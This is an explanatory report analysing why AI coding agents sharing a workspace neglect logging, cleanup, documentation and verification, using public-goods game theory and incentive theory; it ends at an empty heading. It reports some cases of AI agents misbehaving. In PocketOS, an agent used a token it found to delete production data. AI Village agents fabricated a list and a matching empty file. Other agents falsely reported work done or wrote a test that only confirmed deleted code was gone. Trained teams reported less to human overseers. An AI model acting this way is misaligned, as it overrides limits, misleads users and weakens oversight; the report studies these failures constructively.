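# Neglected upkeep in workspaces shared by AI agents: logging, cleanup, documentation and verification

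## What upkeep is and why agents may leave it undone

In a workspace shared by several AI agents, upkeep is the logging, cleanup, documentation and verification that keep the workspace safe and usable but add little to the result of the agent that does them. Suppose five agents each add a feature to the repository that stores an online shop's code and its history. The features are discount codes, refunds, stock alerts, an export of past orders and a new login page. The export agent creates an access key to the customer database for testing and leaves it in a settings file. The refund agent changes the unit for prices from dollars to cents, so a five-dollar discount code now takes off five cents. Each agent's own tests pass, and each reports its task finished. No agent deletes the key, records the new unit or runs the whole shop to check that discount codes still work.

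The agents discussed here are built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Much of the relevant theory is about a simpler kind of agent, the optimizing agent, which chooses its actions to increase a score or reward or to achieve a stated goal. A language-model agent fits that description only roughly. Developers train it partly by rewarding outputs that pass automatic checks, but while it works on a user's task it usually has an instruction to follow and no running score.

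A shared workspace is a codebase, file system or other environment that several agents can read and change. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran software teams of one manager and eight coders who could not see one another's reasoning or conversations. The agents could share what they found only through files in a common directory or, where the set-up allowed, through messages. Most sharing is less deliberate. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found few systems of purposely connected agents outside coding, but they noted that agents working for different people in one organization may interact through the same documents, calendars or codebases. Nobody has assigned the upkeep in such a group, because nobody set it up as a group. Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, can give each agent its own working files, but the agents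 still share branch references and repository metadata, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

Agents often deliver code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept, or merge, before it takes effect. An end-to-end test runs the whole assembled system, here the shop from login to payment, rather than just one part. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it, and free riding is benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. An agent can free ride without intending to, for example because it never noticed that there was something to provide.

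### The four upkeep tasks

Logging means recording what an agent did and why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists what the record of one attempt should contain: the task, the workspace or branch, the starting revision of the code, the commands run, the tests observed and the final revision, if there is one. The agent that has just finished doesn't need this record, but whoever continues the work or investigates a fault does. They discover that it is missing only when it is too late to write one. If customer data leaks from the shop and nothing links the key to the export agent, nobody can reconstruct the incident. Reid and colleagues attribute this difficulty to information being scattered across several agents' contexts, with no single record of the whole. They argue that better records would only partly help, because some harm results from many individually reasonable actions and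 has no decisive step to find. The shop's five-cent discount is a small example of such harm.

Software around the agent can log its commands automatically, but such a log often lacks the agent's reasons for running them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 133 runs in which an agent used a path that no longer existed but was still named in an outdated instruction file. The agent cited the file before its first wrong step in only 2 of those runs.

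Cleanup means removing what a task leaves behind, such as temporary files, obsolete code, running processes and permissions that nobody needs any more. It benefits the system's owner and later agents that the leftovers would otherwise hinder. A leftover key has no effect until it is used, so the omission may go unnoticed for months. The safety risk is that a leftover permission still works. Something similar happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, a coding agent met a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed in an unrelated place and deleted production data in nine seconds. The company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also authorized deletion. No earlier agent had left the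 token behind, but the case shows the damage an agent can do with a permission it happens to find.

Processes can be leftovers too. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the sub-agents it launched may keep running with nobody in charge of them. But cleanup can also destroy information that logging should preserve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of deleting a failed attempt's workspace before asking the same model to try again, which removes the evidence of why the attempt failed.

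Documentation means writing down what the next reader needs to know, such as what changed, how to test the program and what is dangerous to touch. Missing documentation leads to mistakes in somebody else's session, and nobody may connect those mistakes with the missing note. In the shop, the unrecorded hazard is the switch to cents. Outdated notes do similar harm. Many repositories carry an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, that coding tools load at the start of every session. In pyflow, an open-source program for analyzing Python code, this file gave a test command for a folder that had moved in July 2026. When Mehtiyev and colleagues set agents to fix bugs there, the outdated command ran no tests. The agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens text, and because that second command succeeded, the whole call looked successful. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude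 Sonnet 5.5 and the outdated line, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

A false record can be worse than none. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital environment. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

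Verification means checking that work does what it should. An agent has good reason to test its own part, since a failure there would count against it. A test of the combined parts mostly benefits users and other agents, and its absence shows when the parts first run together, possibly in front of a customer. In a shop, for example, refunds and discounts may each work while the prices come out wrong. Reid and colleagues call it a "task verification gap" when no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams tested the assembled product less often than a single agent did. An agent's report of success is no substitute for this check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that declared its work done because the task list implied that the earlier steps were complete, although the earlier attempt had not changed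 the repository.

Upkeep, then, is "low-value" work only for the agent that does it. Correcting the pyflow command, for example, takes a one-line edit. With the wrong line in place, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically used 7.8 tool calls (single commands or file operations) per bug, compared with 5.8 with the right one. This was the only difference in effort that Mehtiyev and colleagues could detect for any case as a whole, and they treat it as exploratory. An agent that has already found the right folder doesn't reduce the work on its current bug by correcting the file. But if fifty later sessions were each delayed by the wrong line to the same extent, they would make about a hundred extra calls in total.

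### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for neglect is that upkeep takes an agent's time and computing resources, while most of the benefit goes to others. To test the whole shop, the login agent would have to start a database, wait through a slow run and perhaps track down a fault in the refund code. Game theory has formal models of this situation, in which each agent may wait for another to act. An experimenter can test this explanation by changing only who supplies the resources or who benefits, for instance by giving the agent a separate allowance for upkeep or assigning it the next ten tasks in the same repository. If the agent then did more upkeep, that would support the explanation. If agents still skip a repair that takes almost no time or computing, the explanation accounts for little of the neglect, unless training has left them with a general habit of stopping early.

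An agent may also skip upkeep that it would do if the reward counted it. This is the measurement explanation, and incentive theory studies the same problem in jobs where only part of the work earns pay. In pyflow, agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with the wrong test command and in 79 of 80 with the right one, so a score that counts fixed bugs is the same whether or not anyone has repaired the file. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Agentic Software Engineering* that passing tests is not enough, because agents' pull requests often contain superficial fixes or "weak engineering hygiene". If the measurement explanation is right, upkeep should rise when it is added to the score, even if it takes as much effort as before. Telling an agent about a new scoring rule also changes its instructions, so a clean comparison needs two copies of one model, one trained with upkeep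 in the reward and one without.

Upkeep may also fall outside an agent's scope because nobody asked for it. Srinivasan and colleagues saw agents in teams keep to their assigned tasks even after observing harm that they would have acted on if working alone. They add that this restraint can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also produce unsafe outcomes, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates. To isolate the effect of scope, a study can change only the wording of the request and keep the agent, the code and the time limit the same. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 cleanup tasks, made by putting old, deleted code back into current versions of open-source projects, where it broke existing tests. When the request called for a general repair without mentioning cleanup, the share of obsolete lines that the three models deleted fell by 28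 to 37 percentage points, while their scores for getting broken tests to pass again moved by about six points at most. Part of that fall may reflect the models' ability to find the problem, though, because a request to remove old code is also a clue that old code is the cause.

Failures of ability include both not noticing that something needs doing and not doing it properly. The full RepoClean set has 200 tasks in which the model is explicitly told to clean up. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23 percent of them, although it deleted 76 percent of the obsolete lines on average. In one task, another model, Kimi K3, removed a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only whether the method was gone. That test passed, but a previously passing test failed.

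If an agent has a clear request, enough time and credit for success but still leaves upkeep undone or does it wrong, the likely reason is a lack of ability. Hints can then help show whether the agent fails to notice what needs doing or fails to do it. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the names of the affected files, the share of the 40 tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol resolved rose from 15 to 27.5 percent, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's share fell from 20 to 17.5 percent. Finding the right files was evidently part of the difficulty for GPT-6.1 Sol but not the main difficulty for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These percentages don't estimate how often agents could manage everyday upkeep, because tasks in the full set require removing, on average, 257 lines from about 16 files, which is much harder than deleting one access key.

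Several explanations can be true at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, rewarding cleanup will not help an agent that cannot tell dead code from live code, nor will teaching it the difference if its instructions cover only the bug. In all 732 runs that Mehtiyev and colleagues analyzed, no agent edited an instruction file. Inability cannot fully explain this, because in 21 runs the agent's final report identified the outdated instruction, and the repair was one line. Effort, measurement and scope are all consistent with the remaining neglect, because the benefit would have gone to later sessions, the success score did not measure the fault, and the prompt contained only a bug report. The experiment varied the instruction line but not the budget, the reward or the assignment, so it cannot show how much each of the three contributed.

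Practical remedies also tend to address several obstacles at once. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes agents at the delivery company DoorDash whose only task is to remove outdated feature flags (switches in the code that turn a function on or off). This task puts cleanup within the agents' scope, gives each agent up to an hour for it and requires them to deliver a tested removal. If such agents clean up well, we cannot tell from that alone which obstacle had stopped other agents.

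Evidence on neglected upkeep comes from economic theory, studies of human commons and open-source software, laboratory games, experiments with agent teams, reviews of finished agent work and records from real projects. Most of it is only partly relevant. The agents in the pyflow and RepoClean experiments worked alone, so they cannot have left work undone because they expected a teammate to do it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams that shared a workspace, but they mainly measured how the teams traded a safety goal against a business goal, not whether they did routine chores. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams outperform solo agents at a substantially higher cost, but did not evaluate the teams' safety.

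## Game theory: when each agent can wait for another to do it

Economists treat shared upkeep mainly as a problem of public goods. In 1954 Paul Samuelson described a class of goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and in 1959 Richard Musgrave added the test of whether a provider can keep anyone from using the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight, which also benefits neighbours who paid nothing for it. A corrected test command in a repository's instruction file is also a public good, because any number of sessions can load the file without using it up, and the agent that corrected it can't charge them for reading it.

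Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good and are less likely to obtain even a little of it. If that holds for AI agents, adding agents to a codebase should make neglect worse, though whether it does depends on the kind of task.

### When the doer's share is smaller than the cost

Suppose doing an upkeep task lowers the doer's payoff by c and raises the payoff of each of the n agents in the workspace, including the doer, by b. The doer's net payoff changes by b − c, so an agent that counts only its own payoff skips the task when c > b. The group's total payoff changes by nb − c, so the task is worth doing when nb > c. Self-interested agents therefore neglect a task that would benefit the group when b < c < nb.

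Suppose that clearing out obsolete files takes one agent 10 minutes and saves 4 minutes for each of five agents, including the one that does it. The group gains 10 minutes overall, but the agent that does the work loses 6. With two agents, the cleanup would save only 8 minutes and wouldn't be worth doing. With three or more it is worth doing, and each further agent adds 4 minutes to what the group loses by neglecting it. The agent that does the work loses 6 minutes whatever the size of the group, so in this simple case a larger group doesn't make any agent more inclined to neglect the cleanup.

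Suppose each of the five agents has one such task among its own files. If all five do theirs, each spends 10 minutes, saves 20 and finishes 10 ahead. An agent that skips its task while the other four do theirs finishes 16 ahead, and an agent that is the only one to do it finishes 6 behind. Skipping is better by 6 minutes whatever the others do, so all five skip, and each gains nothing instead of 10 minutes. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that nobody is free riding in this outcome, because nobody has produced anything to ride on. Searching the workspace for agents that benefit from their teammates' cleanup would therefore not reveal the problem.

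The assumption that all agents benefit equally is a simplification. Correcting the outdated test command in pyflow, for example, would have helped only later sessions. When b is zero for the agent doing the work, even a one-line edit takes more time than it saves that agent. But if an agent had ten more tasks in the same repository and the 10-minute cleanup saved it 4 minutes on each, it would gain a net 30 minutes and would do the work even if it ignored the benefit to its teammates.

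Olson's remedy was to give contributors a private benefit, as trade unions do when they offer members discounted insurance. For the agent in the example, any reward worth more than 6 minutes would be enough. If it were asked to do the cleanup without a reward, it would still lose time by doing it, although a language-model agent that follows instructions might well comply.

### When one volunteer is enough

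Some upkeep needs doing only once. If one agent runs the end-to-end test on the assembled shop, running it again on the same code adds very little. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone, and each player would rather somebody else volunteered. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) illustrates it with a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Every passing driver wants it repaired, and every driver can assume that another has already reported it.

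If at least one of n agents runs the test, every agent receives a benefit B. Each agent that runs it also loses c, which is smaller than B. If nobody runs it, everyone gets zero. Unlike the 10-minute cleanup, the test is worth running even for an agent working alone. The best choice now depends on what the other agents do, because an agent does better to skip the test if someone else will run it and to run it if nobody else will.

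A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has n equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, one for each possible volunteer (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*). Any of these would serve the group well, but identical agents that cannot communicate have no way to settle on one. The usual prediction for them is the symmetric equilibrium, in which every agent abstains with the same probability, q.

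An agent that volunteers gets B − c for certain. An agent that abstains gets B unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Its expected payoff is therefore B(1 − q^(n−1)). An agent will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it:

B − c = B(1 − q^(n−1))

Cancelling B from both sides gives q^(n−1) = c/B, so each agent abstains with probability q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^n = (c/B)^(n/(n−1)).

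Suppose the test takes 10 minutes and spares each agent 40 minutes of later repairs, so that c/B is 0.25. An agent on its own runs the test for certain. In groups, the formulas give these figures:

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent runs the test | Chance that nobody runs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Each agent does less in a larger group, as one would expect. The group as a whole also fails more often, which is less intuitive because more agents could step in. This follows from the indifference condition. For an agent to be indifferent between running the test and waiting, the chance that all its teammates abstain must be 25 percent, however many teammates it has. The test goes undone when they all abstain and the agent does too, and the agent's own chance of abstaining rises from 25 percent in a pair to 86 percent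 in a group of ten. The failure rate therefore rises towards 25 percent as the group grows, but never exceeds it.

Agents gain nothing by waiting for one another, because each agent's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium is B − c, or 30 minutes, the same as if it volunteered every time. If the five agents had one named tester, that agent would get 30 minutes and the others 40, an average of 38. The named agent would have no reason to refuse if it believed that nobody else would run the test, because 30 minutes is better than none. This makes the volunteer's dilemma easier to solve than the cleanup problem, in which a named agent still loses 6 minutes by complying. Diekmann concluded that game theory gives a definite answer about what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely beforehand.

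Assigning several agents to check the same work can make the checking less reliable. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that adding staff to a critical operation can have this effect, because each person may rely on the others. In the table, for example, a single checker always checks, but with two checkers who have the same costs and benefits, 6 percent of the time neither checks because each leaves the job to the other.

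Tasks that need more than one contributor are even more fragile. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyses games in which the group benefits only if at least k members contribute. If a repository accepts a change only after two of four agents have reviewed it, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to review, because one review achieves nothing on its own. This is the only symmetric equilibrium if the effort of a review exceeds about 44 percent of what each agent gains from the change. At 20 percent there is a better one, in which each agent reviews with a probability of about 0.69 and the change gets at least two reviews about 91 percent of the time. Olson was right about this kind of task, since Nöldeke and Peña proved that in the best symmetric equilibrium both the chance of success and each member's payoff fall as the group grows,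 and a large enough group may provide nothing.

### What people do in the volunteer's dilemma

Experiments with people support only part of this theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that they confirm that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically don't find the predicted increase in how often larger groups go without a volunteer. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found instead that larger groups went without a volunteer less often.

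*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which each bystander was less likely to help when there were more of them, but the victim was more likely to get help. One participant, the victim, started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before helping. With one bystander, 61 percent chose to help at once, compared with 18 percent with two and 11 percent with four. The share who would never help rose from 25 to 29 to 35 percent across the same group sizes. Still, 75 percent of victims got help from a single bystander, 93 percent from a pair and 98 percent from a group of four.

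Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people. Roughly 30 percent of participants never helped in any group, and the rest were willing to help but preferred that someone else did it first. The chance that four people drawn independently from such a population would all be unwilling to help is less than 1 percent. Bergstrom and colleagues found a third type, people who want to be the one who helps even when others would do it. A group needs only one such person for the task to get done, and they made up between 15 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the cost of helping and whether helpers got public recognition.

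In the largest groups, people volunteered far more than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people make a single decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of 3 and 21 percent in the group of about 100, where the symmetric equilibrium is below 1 percent. About twenty people in that group therefore paid when one volunteer would have been enough. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but groups of 3 did only 67 percent of the time at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. Only four groups were larger than 15, so the figures for those sizes are rough, but they suggest that large human groups are more likely to duplicate a simple task than to neglect it.

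Random error could produce the same pattern, since a larger group has more members who might volunteer on a whim. Goeree and colleagues could account for their results by assuming some noise in each player's choices. Either way, large groups succeed because their members don't all do the same thing. It is reasonable to expect that of strangers in a laboratory, but doubtful that five copies of the same model would vary in this way.

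### Whose effort counts

The volunteer's dilemma describes upkeep that one agent can do for everyone, but other upkeep depends on what every agent does. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) distinguished three cases, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the lowest effort (weakest link) or the highest effort (best shot).

Routine cleanup of temporary files and dead code depends mostly on total effort, because it makes no difference who removes which file. The agent with the most to gain relative to the effort it must spend therefore does all the work. Suppose the first minute of cleanup saves an ordinary agent 3 minutes, and each further minute saves half as much as the one before. An ordinary agent working alone would stop after two minutes, since the third would save it only 45 seconds. An agent that uses the workspace twice as much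 saves twice as much, so it continues for three minutes, after which no other agent has any reason to do more. But if there are four ordinary agents and one heavy user, the fourth and fifth minutes would still save the group more time than they take, so the group would do best with five minutes of cleanup but gets only three.

Removing credentials is closer to the weakest-link case. If the export agent leaves its database key behind, it hardly matters how carefully the other four cleaned up. No agent gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so the agent with the least to gain for its effort sets the standard for all. That might be an agent that will never use the workspace again. Strictly speaking, this agent isn't free riding, because its teammates' care doesn't protect it. Larger groups are more likely to leave a key behind. If each agent independently removes its keys 95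 percent of the time, a group of five leaves none behind 77 percent of the time, and a group of twenty only 36 percent. Logging can have the same structure when a fault has passed through several agents' work and a single missing record is enough to prevent anyone from tracing it.

An end-to-end test and the correction of a wrong line in an instruction file are the clearest examples of a best shot. One good effort is enough, and in equilibrium one agent makes it while the rest do nothing. The volunteer's dilemma is the version where effort is all or nothing and the players are identical. Real agents often differ. For instance, the agent that finishes last has the complete shop available and can test it with the least effort, so it is the natural volunteer if the others know that it is last.

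Documentation tasks differ in whether an agent can wait for another to do them. Any agent can correct a wrong folder name, so that is a best-shot task. But only the refund agent knows, at the time, that it has switched prices from dollars to cents. It has no other agent to wait for, so the volunteer's dilemma can't explain a failure to record the change.

How a team organises a task can also change which case it falls under. When agents write tests for different parts of the shop, their efforts add up. But if the owner won't release the shop until every part has a passing test, the slowest or most careless agent determines when it ships.

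### Where the models apply to AI agents

All these models assume that each agent weighs its own costs against its own benefits. When agents share a single payoff, their own interests don't conflict with the group's. If the owner scores the whole team on the total time it saves, the 10-minute cleanup that saves the group 20 minutes raises every agent's score, including the score of the agent that does it. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who wrote *The Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), with the point that the joint plan with the highest common payoff is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by departing from it alone. Free riding can therefore explain neglected upkeep only where the agents' rewards differ.

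Agents can have different rewards even when they work for the same owner. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is about assistants that act for different users, where each may serve its own user well while the collective outcome is poor. The five agents in the shop all work for one owner, but if their training rewarded each of them only for passing its own tests, they are in much the same position as agents with five different owners. Upkeep is then unrewarded work of the kind that incentive theory studies.

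Agents that share a payoff have no motive to neglect upkeep, but they can still neglect it because they don't know what the others are doing. If the five agents from the table aim for the highest total payoff, still without communicating and all with the same probability of abstaining, the best probability is (c/nB)^(1/(n−1)), or about 0.47. The chance that nobody runs the test then drops from 18 percent to about 2 percent, but the team runs it 2.6 times on average when once would be enough. Each agent ends up with about 34 minutes, compared with 30 for the self-interested agents and 38 for a team with one named tester. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves that a team in this position is at an equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by changing only its own behaviour, and doing better requires someone to give the agents different roles.

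Agents in a cooperative team may also neglect upkeep without making any strategic calculation. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute some of what they saw in their software teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to act less on a problem than that member would alone. Campos-Mercade suggests a way to tell this apart from strategic waiting. A person who feels less responsible should not help at all, while one who hopes somebody else will go first should help late, and late help was the main difference between the small and large groups in that experiment. The same comparison would be possible with agents that stay in the workspace until the project ends. If such an agent runs the test only after its teammates have finished without doing so, it was probably waiting. But many coding agents stop as soon as their own task is complete, so they have no chance to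 act later.

The symmetric equilibrium also assumes that agents choose independently. Copies of one model that read the same files and instructions may instead all run the test or all leave it. If 30 percent of people are unwilling to help, a group of four strangers almost always contains someone who will. But if there is a 30 percent chance that a model is unwilling, and all four agents are copies that behave alike, the group fails 30 percent of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Diekmann considered a hopeful version of this, superrationality, in which players who know that they reason alike choose the strategy that would be best if all of them adopted it. In practice, copies have different tasks and there is randomness in the text they generate, so they probably fall between independence and perfect agreement. On reasoning tasks, at least, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent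 Reasoning* (2026) found that groups from one model family deteriorated more steeply than mixed groups.

Language-model agents also don't always behave as if effort for others were something to avoid. The agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) did one another favours that their own tasks didn't require. The favours stopped completely when each agent was instructed to edit only the resources its own task needed, and the agents still completed all of their own tasks. Players in Diekmann's game would have had no reason to do those favours, and an instruction that didn't change their payoffs would not have changed what they did.

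## Incentive theory: when only part of the work is rewarded

Even an agent that works alone may neglect upkeep if its score covers only part of its work. Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer pays a worker whose duties compete for the same time. In one of their examples, a factory worker makes goods and looks after a machine. If paid by the piece, the worker may make more goods but abuse the machine or neglect its care.

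### Two kinds of work and one measure

Suppose the worker spends m hours on work that the employer can measure and u hours on work that the employer can't. The personal cost of the effort, C(m + u), depends only on the total, so an hour of either kind is equally tiring. The employer pays a fixed salary s plus a rate a for each hour's worth of measured output. On average, the worker's payoff is

am + s − C(m + u)

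An extra hour of measured work raises the worker's pay by *a*, while an extra hour of unmeasured work adds nothing, and both add the same amount to the worker's cost. If *a* is above zero, the worker therefore does no unmeasured work and keeps doing measured work until another hour would cost as much as it pays. Raising *a* leads to more measured work but still no unmeasured work.

The outcome is different when the rate is zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work some hours without any incentive. Neither kind of work pays extra, so the worker is willing to divide those hours as the employer asks. The employer gets fewer hours in total, but gets some of both kinds of work. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, a fixed salary is the best contract of this form, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain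 why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A bonus for speed would give the builder less reason to take care over details.

A weak reward can be best when the two kinds of work compete only partly. Let B_m and B_u be the value to the employer of another hour of each kind, and suppose that each extra hour of measured work displaces d hours of unmeasured work. If the worker does some of both and is indifferent to risk, the best rate is

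a = B_m − dB_u

If a measured hour is worth 1, an unmeasured hour is worth 1.5 and d is one half, the best rate is 0.25, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If dB_u is larger than B_m, any reward for the measured work does more harm than good. But d can be negative. For example, if writing notes helps an agent find its own bugs faster, a stronger reward for features would lead it to write more notes.

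### An agent with ten hours

Suppose an agent has ten hours and earns one point for each hour of feature work. The owner values an hour of feature work as much as an hour saved for a later worker. The first hour of documentation saves later workers 6 hours, and each further hour saves half as much as the one before.

The agent gets the most points by spending all ten hours on features, but that work is worth only 10 to the group. The group would do best with seven hours of features and three of documentation, worth 7 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 17.5. A fourth hour of documentation would save only 45 minutes.

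Now suppose the owner adds a bonus of b points for every hour the documentation saves. The agent will spend another hour on documentation as long as b times the hours saved by that work is more than the one point it could earn from features.

| Bonus per hour saved | Hours of documentation | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 3 | 17.5 |
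| 2 | 4 | 17.25 |

A bonus of 0.1 has no effect, but a bonus of 0.2 recovers two thirds of the possible gain, because the first hour of documentation is so useful. The owner also loses little by setting the bonus too high. The reward for features matters as much as the bonus. If the bonus stays at 1 and feature work starts to earn 2 points an hour, the agent cuts its documentation from three hours to two. If feature work earns 4 points an hour, the agent documents for only one hour.

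An owner can rarely observe how much time a document saves. If the owner rewards hours of writing instead, a rate of 0.9 points per hour produces no documentation, while a rate of 1.1 produces ten hours of documentation and no features. Rewarding at most three hours would produce the right amount, but the owner would still have to check the documentation's quality.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two identical workers should have different jobs, with one doing all the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and the other doing the rest under weaker ones. This is an argument for a separate upkeep agent. However, they caution that an employer can't always split tasks this way. A separate upkeep agent also might not have known about the refund agent's switch to cents.

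### Rewards in training

Language-model agents receive no wages, but reinforcement learning has a similar effect. A program scores many attempts at a task, and the training procedure makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the reward might be

R = P − kT

where P is the share of tests that pass, T is the time or number of tokens (pieces of text) that the attempt takes, and k is the penalty for each unit. Passing tests is a weaker standard than being ready to merge, and upkeep can be part of the difference. If an agent spends another 1,000 tokens on a note for its successors, P stays the same and the reward falls by 1,000k. With k at zero the note costs nothing, unless the agent runs out of time for the tests.

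An agent's reward also counts only what happens within an episode, which is one attempt from the first instruction to the last action. Correcting pyflow's instruction file would not have raised an agent's reward in an episode that covered a single bug. In a longer episode, if the reward penalizes time, the 10-minute cleanup that saves an agent 4 minutes on each later task would raise its reward once three such tasks followed.

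Developers could instead add upkeep to the score, but they can't list everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts, which are routinely incomplete because nobody can specify or enforce every duty. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the gap between what matters and what the score covers widens as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. Similarly, five features in the shop need five tests of their own, but they also form ten pairs, any of which might clash. Wang and Huang assume that checking each quality takes separate effort. One end-to-end test can cover many pairs at once, so the shop's owner may be able to keep up better than their theorem suggests.

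### Shared rewards and individual credit

A shared team score removes the motive to free ride, but it can still leave some upkeep unrewarded. If the score counts features delivered by Friday, a note that helps a teammate on Thursday earns indirect credit, but a note that helps a new agent next month earns none unless developers reward such work separately, for instance with a bonus for sharing information. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe the same problem in computer networks. Even if routers choose the paths that are best for current traffic as a whole, they may do worse over time than they could, because their choices also affect later traffic.

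A shared score also makes it hard to tell whose actions helped. Suppose a cleanup improves the combined result of five agents by 10 minutes, while each agent's own result varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The combined result then has a standard deviation of about 67 minutes, so estimating the benefit with a standard error of 5 minutes would take about 360 attempts with the cleanup and 360 without. If only one agent's result varied, 72 of each would be enough.

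Training on a shared score can reinforce idleness, because an agent that contributes nothing to a successful team gets full credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that when two agents were trained together, the one responsible for the reasoning often produced blank steps and left the work to its partner. This looks like free riding, although the agents had no conflict of interest.

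Difference rewards are one answer to the credit problem. Agent i receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

D_i = G(with i) − G(without i)

Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. They proved that an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's result, because nothing it does affects the second term. For example, the end-to-end test takes 10 minutes and saves each of five agents 40. If only one agent runs it, that agent earns 190 minutes. If two agents run it, each gets −10, so the reward discourages both neglect and duplication. The reward works less well for weakest-link tasks. If two agents have each left a database key behind and an intruder needs only one, neither agent earns anything by removing its own key while the other remains.

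The second term is also hard to obtain, because it describes something that didn't happen. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), calculating it requires either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and someone has to choose what the agent would have done instead. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to language models by removing one agent and keeping the others fixed, but it needs a different rule for the agent that gives the final answer, because without it there is no answer to score. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), difference rewards gave slightly worse results than a shared reward, partly because the remaining agent was in an unfamiliar situation and could compensate for what was missing.

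For documentation, the comparison is at least feasible. A developer could give the same later tasks to fresh agents with and without a document and reward the document's author for the time saved, which the owner in the ten-hour example couldn't observe. But the difference reward leaves out the benefit to later workers if G does.

Teams can learn some upkeep without individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine copies of one model on a single shared reward with a time limit. During training, the share of attempts in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. However, reporting to human overseers fell persistently in two of three test scenarios, one about an AI takeover and one about a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect it fell because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though their experiments didn't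 isolate the cause. This fits the multitask model, in which agents do more of the work that improves the score and may do less of the rest.

### Attention to the grader

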